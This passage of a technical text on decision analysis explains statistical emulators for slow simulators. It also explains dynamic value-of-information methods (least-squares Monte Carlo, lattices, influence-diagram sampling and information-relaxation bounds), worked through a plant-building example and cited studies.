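*Gaussian process emulation for exploring complex infectious disease models* notes that more realistic simulators tend to be slower and to have more inputs. Bickel and colleagues give reservoir simulators as a reason to limit the number of end points in a tree. Some models are too slow even for an ordinary sample. In *Quantitative mapping of force–pCa curves to whole‐heart contraction and relaxation*, one run of a heart simulator takes four to ten hours. At four hours each, 27,000 runs would take about 12 years on one processor.

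An emulator is a fast statistical approximation to a slow model. *Introduction to Metamodeling for Reducing Computational Burden of Advanced Analyses* (Degeling, IJzerman and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build one. The analyst chooses sets of input values, runs the model on each set, fits a function to the results and tests its predictions on separate runs. The emulator then replaces the model in the value-of-information calculation. The heart model's emulator takes about a second per prediction.

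An emulator predicts the payoff from all the inputs, whereas regression for partial EVPI uses only the inputs of interest. Chávez and Henrion's linear method is in effect a very simple emulator, so three draws are enough to fit it to the plant.

Degeling and colleagues illustrate the saving from an emulator with a hypothetical cancer drug model that takes a minute to run. Nested sampling with 2,500 outer and 5,000 inner draws needs 12.5 million runs, which would take more than 1,000 days on eight processor cores. An emulator that takes a tenth of a second per run would finish in two days, plus the time to build it. Regression would need far fewer runs of the original model, and a sample of 5,000 would take about ten hours on the same computer.

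In *Gaussian Process Metamodeling in Bayesian Value of Information Analysis*, Rojnik and Naveršnik calculated partial EVPI for six groups of inputs to a real model of breast cancer screening. A Gaussian process emulator cut the computing time from 44 years to 47 days and performed better than a linear emulator. The most valuable information concerned sojourn times, the periods during which screening can detect a cancer before it causes symptoms.

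The number of runs needed to build an emulator depends on the model and the fitting method. *Quantitative global sensitivity analysis of a biologically based dose-response pregnancy model* describes how researchers screened the inputs of a thyroid model, then built an emulator from 250 runs. Degeling and colleagues say several other types of emulator typically need 500 or more. If 250 runs per option were enough for the evacuation model, the analyst would need 6,750 runs, which would take just under five days at a minute each. Nested sampling for all nine inputs with the emulator would then take another two weeks at a tenth of a second per prediction. Using the emulator to generate 1,000 draws for regression instead would take 45 minutes.

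Some simulators are slow enough to make even the first step difficult. *Modelling social care provision in an agent-based framework with kinship networks* reports a sensitivity analysis of five inputs that took six weeks on 27 processor cores, even with an emulator. A single run of the simulation could take more than a day.

An emulator also adds its own error. *Gaussian process emulation to improve efficiency of computationally intensive multidisease models* cites an emulator for microbial communities that was about 220 times as efficient as the original model and explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in that model's outputs. If an emulator of the plant reproduced only 83% of the payoff's variance, the estimate of total EVPI would be about £1.36 million, which is 11% too low.

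Tappenden and colleagues suggest checking for this by calculating total EVPI with both the emulator and the original model. They did this for a model of multiple sclerosis treatments, but could not check the partial EVPIs directly because nested sampling on the original model would have taken too long. If the original model is fast enough to run nested sampling for a few inputs, they suggest using a linear emulator to find the inputs worth learning about, then running nested sampling on the original model for only those inputs.

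## When further decisions follow the information

After learning about demand, a firm might pay for more information, build half the plant, or put the choice off for a year instead of deciding at once. The value of the first piece of information then depends on the later decisions, so the analyst has to roll back over all of them.

Let s be the state at stage t, meaning everything the decision maker knows by then that affects later payoffs. Let r_t(s, a) be the expected payoff from action a at that stage, and W_t(s) the expected total from stage t onwards if every decision from then on is the best one available. After the last decision W is zero. Before that,

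W_t(s) = max_a { r_t(s, a) + E[ W_{t+1}(s′) | s, a ] }

where s′ is the next state. The expectation is the value of continuing. It depends only on what the decision maker knows at stage t, and when s is continuous the analyst needs it at every value of s. Each stage therefore has the same difficulty as partial EVPI, an average inside a maximum, and the stages are nested inside one another.

### Waiting to learn about demand

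Suppose the firm can build now, or pay £0.5 million to wait until it knows X and then decide whether to build. Building now is worth £1 million. If the firm waits, it builds only when X is above −1. This plan is worth £1.763 million on average before the £0.5 million payment and £1.263 million after it, so the firm should wait.

An analyst with a set of simulated paths might instead pick the better of building and staying out on each path. The average would be 2.534 − 0.5 = £2.034 million, which is too high because the choice on each path also uses Y. This error can change the decision. If waiting cost £1 million, waiting would be worth £0.763 million, less than building now, but the path-by-path figure would be £1.534 million.

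In a model with a further stage, the firm can pay another £0.5 million to learn Y after it learns X and before it decides. This is worthwhile only when X leaves the choice fairly uncertain, which for these numbers means X between −4.11 and 2.11. Outside that range, the firm decides without learning Y.

| Plan | Expected value (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Build now | 1.000 |
| Wait for X, then decide | 1.263 |
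| Wait for X and Y in every case | 1.534 |
| Wait for X, then wait for Y only if X is between −4.11 and 2.11 | 1.610 |

If the analyst chooses the whole plan path by path, the firm never waits. It builds immediately on the good paths, stays out on the bad ones and gets £2.534 million. This mistake therefore overstates the project's value and makes paying for information look pointless.

Planning as if nothing more will be learned is the opposite mistake. Hong criticises the usual approach to managing oil reservoirs for this. Engineers update their reservoir model whenever new data arrive and then optimise production, but each time they ignore what they will learn later, so their strategy may not be the best. A firm that planned the plant this way would compare building with staying out, build now, and give up £0.61 million.

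### Lattices and trees

The most direct way to solve the recursion is to simulate new branches at every stage. With 100 branches at each of five stages, this method requires ten billion paths.

A lattice is a tree whose branches rejoin, so that a rise followed by a fall leads to the same node as a fall followed by a rise. This makes it much smaller than an ordinary tree. *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems* (Smith, 2005) compares the two for a ten-year oil project. The lattice has 66 nodes and the tree has 2,047, before counting any decisions. With 30 periods, the lattice has 465 nodes and the tree has more than a billion.

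Branches can rejoin only if the future depends on the current state and not on the path that led to it. Learning often breaks this condition, because different histories leave the decision maker with different beliefs. In an inventory problem from Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, a shop never observes the true distribution of demand and has to infer it from past sales. With five periods and 19 possible levels of demand, finding the best policy meant solving about 138,000 optimisation problems. With ten periods and three possible ordering costs, it would mean solving about a trillion.

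### Least-squares Monte Carlo

Regression on simulated paths avoids the branching. Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, use least squares to estimate the value of continuing for the holder of an American option, who can exercise it at any time before it expires. The idea is slightly older: Stentoft, in *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation*, traces it back at least to a 1996 paper by Carriere. For a general decision problem, the analyst takes these steps:

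1. Simulate many paths from start to finish, recording the state at each decision and the payoffs along the way.
2. Go to the last decision and regress the payoff of each option on the state at that point.
3. On each path, choose the option with the highest fitted value, and record the payoff that this option actually yields on that path.
4. Move back one decision, regress the recorded payoffs on the earlier state to estimate the value of continuing, choose again and update the record.
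5. At the start, average the recorded payoffs for each possible first action and take the best.

For the plant with two chances to wait, the last decision needs no regression, because the firm knows both inputs and builds if V is positive. At the decision before that, the firm knows only X. The analyst regresses V on X to value building, and regresses max(V, 0) − 0.5 on X to value waiting again. In the draw with X = +0.8 and Y = −4.5, the firm waits again, learns that the plant would lose money and doesn't build, so the recorded payoff is −0.5. With X = +4.1, it builds without waiting again.

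Recording the actual payoffs in step 3 protects the answer from a poor fit. Suppose the analyst fits a straight line, although the true value of waiting again is a curve in X. In a large sample the line is 2.03 + 0.58X, and the firm waits again when X is between −3.51 and 2.46. That range is slightly wrong, but the options are almost equally good near its ends, so the plan still earns £1.606 million, £4,000 less than the best plan. Carrying back the fitted values instead of the actual payoffs would have given an estimate of £1.784 million, because the line is too high over most of the range where the firm waits.

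Smith applies the method to the oil project. The company owns 75% of the field, and in year 5 it can buy its partner's 25% for $40 million, sell its own share for $100 million, or carry on. Smith simulated 10,000 paths without any change of ownership and regressed the value of the cash flows after year 5 on the oil price p and the operating cost c in that year:

estimated value of continuing = −18.49 + 9.77p − 10.06c

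in millions of dollars. The company sells if this estimate is below $100 million and buys if it is above $120 million, since a third of the estimate is then worth more than the $40 million price. With this rule the project is worth $421 million, compared with $392 million if the company always carries on.

The $29 million difference is a value of information. If the company had to commit today, carrying on would be worth about $114 million in year 5, buying out the partner $112.5 million and selling $100 million. Carrying on is therefore the baseline option, and the whole gain comes from knowing the price and cost before choosing. With a lattice that tracked only the total value of the project, instead of price and cost separately, the estimated gain was $19.6 million.

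In Smith's example a straight line is the right shape, so sampling is the only source of error. Smith notes that extra uncertain inputs add little work, but the work grows with the number of decisions and alternatives, as it does in a decision tree. Each alternative at each decision may need its own regression, and sometimes its own simulation.

Companies can also learn by starting a project. Fedorov, Hagspiel and Lerdahl, in *Real options approach for a staged field development with optional wells*, study a small oil field where the first wells reveal the production rate. The operator then decides each year whether to drill more. Regressing on both the production rate and the oil price gives the combinations of the two at which drilling becomes worthwhile. Waiting has a cost, as it does for the plant, because it delays income and may lose some oil. Fedorov and colleagues assume that the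 first wells reveal the production rate perfectly, so in this respect their estimate of the value of staging is an upper limit.

### Sampling an influence diagram

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a network, with one node for each decision, uncertain quantity and component of the payoff. Arrows into a decision show what the decision maker will know when making it. Charnes and Shenoy solve such diagrams by sampling, again starting from the last decision. For each combination of values that the decision maker might know, they simulate only the unknown quantities that matter for that decision and choose the option with the highest average payoff. They keep these choices as the rule for that decision, then move back to the previous one.

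Their prospector's last decision is whether to use the second extraction technique. In the simulation, its value was −$2,891 for a well with some oil and +$5,036 for a well with a lot (the exact values are −$3,000 and +$5,000), so the prospector should use it only in the richer well. One stage earlier, the prospector drills unless the seismic test finds no promising structure. The best plan starts with the test and has an expected profit of $23,400, compared with $21,000 for drilling without it. The test is therefore worth $12,400 before its $10,000 cost, about a third of the $35,000 that perfect knowledge of the oil would be worth.

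Charnes and Shenoy found a plan within $1,000 of the best in only 56 of 100 runs with at most 100 iterations per estimate, and in 96 of 100 runs with a limit of 10,000. The chance of error is high because the first choice depends on a difference of only $2,400 between payoffs that vary by tens of thousands of dollars.

The method needs a separate simulation for every combination of known values, so it cannot easily handle a continuous quantity that the decision maker observes before choosing. Charnes and Shenoy had to discretise the share price to value an option with 30 exercise dates. They used a grid with 25-cent steps, simulated one period ahead from each point and interpolated between points. For an option to sell at $40, their estimates averaged $3.172, compared with an analytic value of $3.173. The work grows only in proportion to the number of dates, but a grid over several observed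 quantities would grow as fast as a decision tree, so regression has the advantage there.

### A lower bound from fresh paths

No policy that uses only available information has a higher expected value than the best such policy. An analyst who has found a policy by regression or sampling can therefore simulate new paths, apply the policy unchanged, and average the payoffs. Apart from random error, this average is a lower bound on the value of the best policy.

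The analyst must use new paths, just as detecting an overfitted regression requires new draws. Charnes and Shenoy's stage-by-stage estimate is biased upwards, like nested sampling with a small inner loop, and they suggest averaging it with the estimate from a fresh simulation. If the analyst keeps the two estimates separate instead, the lower one is still a lower bound.

### An upper bound from foresight

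The path-by-path calculation gives an upper bound, because someone who sees the whole path can do at least as well as any policy on that path. Brown and Smith (2022) warn in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that this bound is often weak. Balseiro and Brown (2019) explain in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* that this is because perfect information is very valuable in many problems.

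Brown and colleagues tighten the bound by charging a penalty for using foresight. Let r(a) be the total payoff from a sequence of actions a on a given path, and let z(a) be a penalty that averages zero for every policy that uses only available information. For any such policy,

E[ r(policy) ] = E[ r(policy) − z(policy) ] ≤ E[ max_a { r(a) − z(a) } ]

The equality holds because the penalty averages zero, and the inequality holds because the maximum on each path is at least as large as the policy's value on that path. To construct a penalty, the analyst takes an estimate of the future value and subtracts its expectation given what the decision maker knows at that point.

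If the firm has waited for X, building pays 1 + X + Y, and its expectation is 1 + X. The ideal penalty for building is the difference, Y. Subtracting it leaves the larger of 1 + X and 0 on each path, so the bound on the value of waiting is exactly £1.263 million. In a real problem the analyst would not know the ideal penalty, but an approximate one may be good enough. Suppose the analyst uses 0.8Y, and has a rough policy of building after waiting if X is positive:

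| Estimate of the value of waiting for X | £ million |
|---|---|
| Rough policy on fresh paths | 1.197 |
| True value | 1.263 |
| Foresight with a penalty of 0.8Y | 1.302 |
| Foresight without a penalty | 2.034 |

Without knowing the true value, the analyst can tell that the rough policy loses at most £105,000 and that waiting is better than building now.

These figures assume that the firm has foresight only after it has waited. If the firm could also foresee X at the start, it would never pay to wait. It would build at once if 1 + X was positive and otherwise stay out. The bound would then rise to £1.763 million even with the ideal penalty on Y, so the analyst would also need a penalty for using foresight of X. Brown and Smith prove that with ideal penalties at every stage, each simulated path gives exactly the value of the best plan.

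Brown and colleagues test the method on an option to sell a share for $110 within a year, when the share price starts at $100 and both its volatility and the interest rate change at random. Their policy for exercising the option treats volatility and interest rates as constant, and gives a lower bound of $13.42 on the option's value. Perfect foresight gives an upper bound of $22.84 without a penalty and $13.68 with one. With a penalty and foresight of volatility and interest rates but not share prices, the upper bound falls to $13.52, so the simple policy is within 1% of the best.

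They also estimated penalties with an inner simulation, which brings back the bias of nested sampling. In one version the upper bound was $17.74 with ten inner trials and $13.58 with 1,000. The bound is still valid on average if the estimated penalties are unbiased, but noise makes it looser. Even 25 inner trials took 5.6 hours.

A wide gap between the bounds can help the analyst improve the policy. In one version of the inventory problem, where the aim is to minimize cost, a simple ordering policy gave an upper bound of $111 and foresight gave a lower bound of $92. Brown and colleagues compared the orders and found that the shop with foresight ordered less just before demand fell. They changed the policy and the penalty to allow for the cost of holding unsold stock after such a fall, and the bounds narrowed to $107.0 and $107.5.
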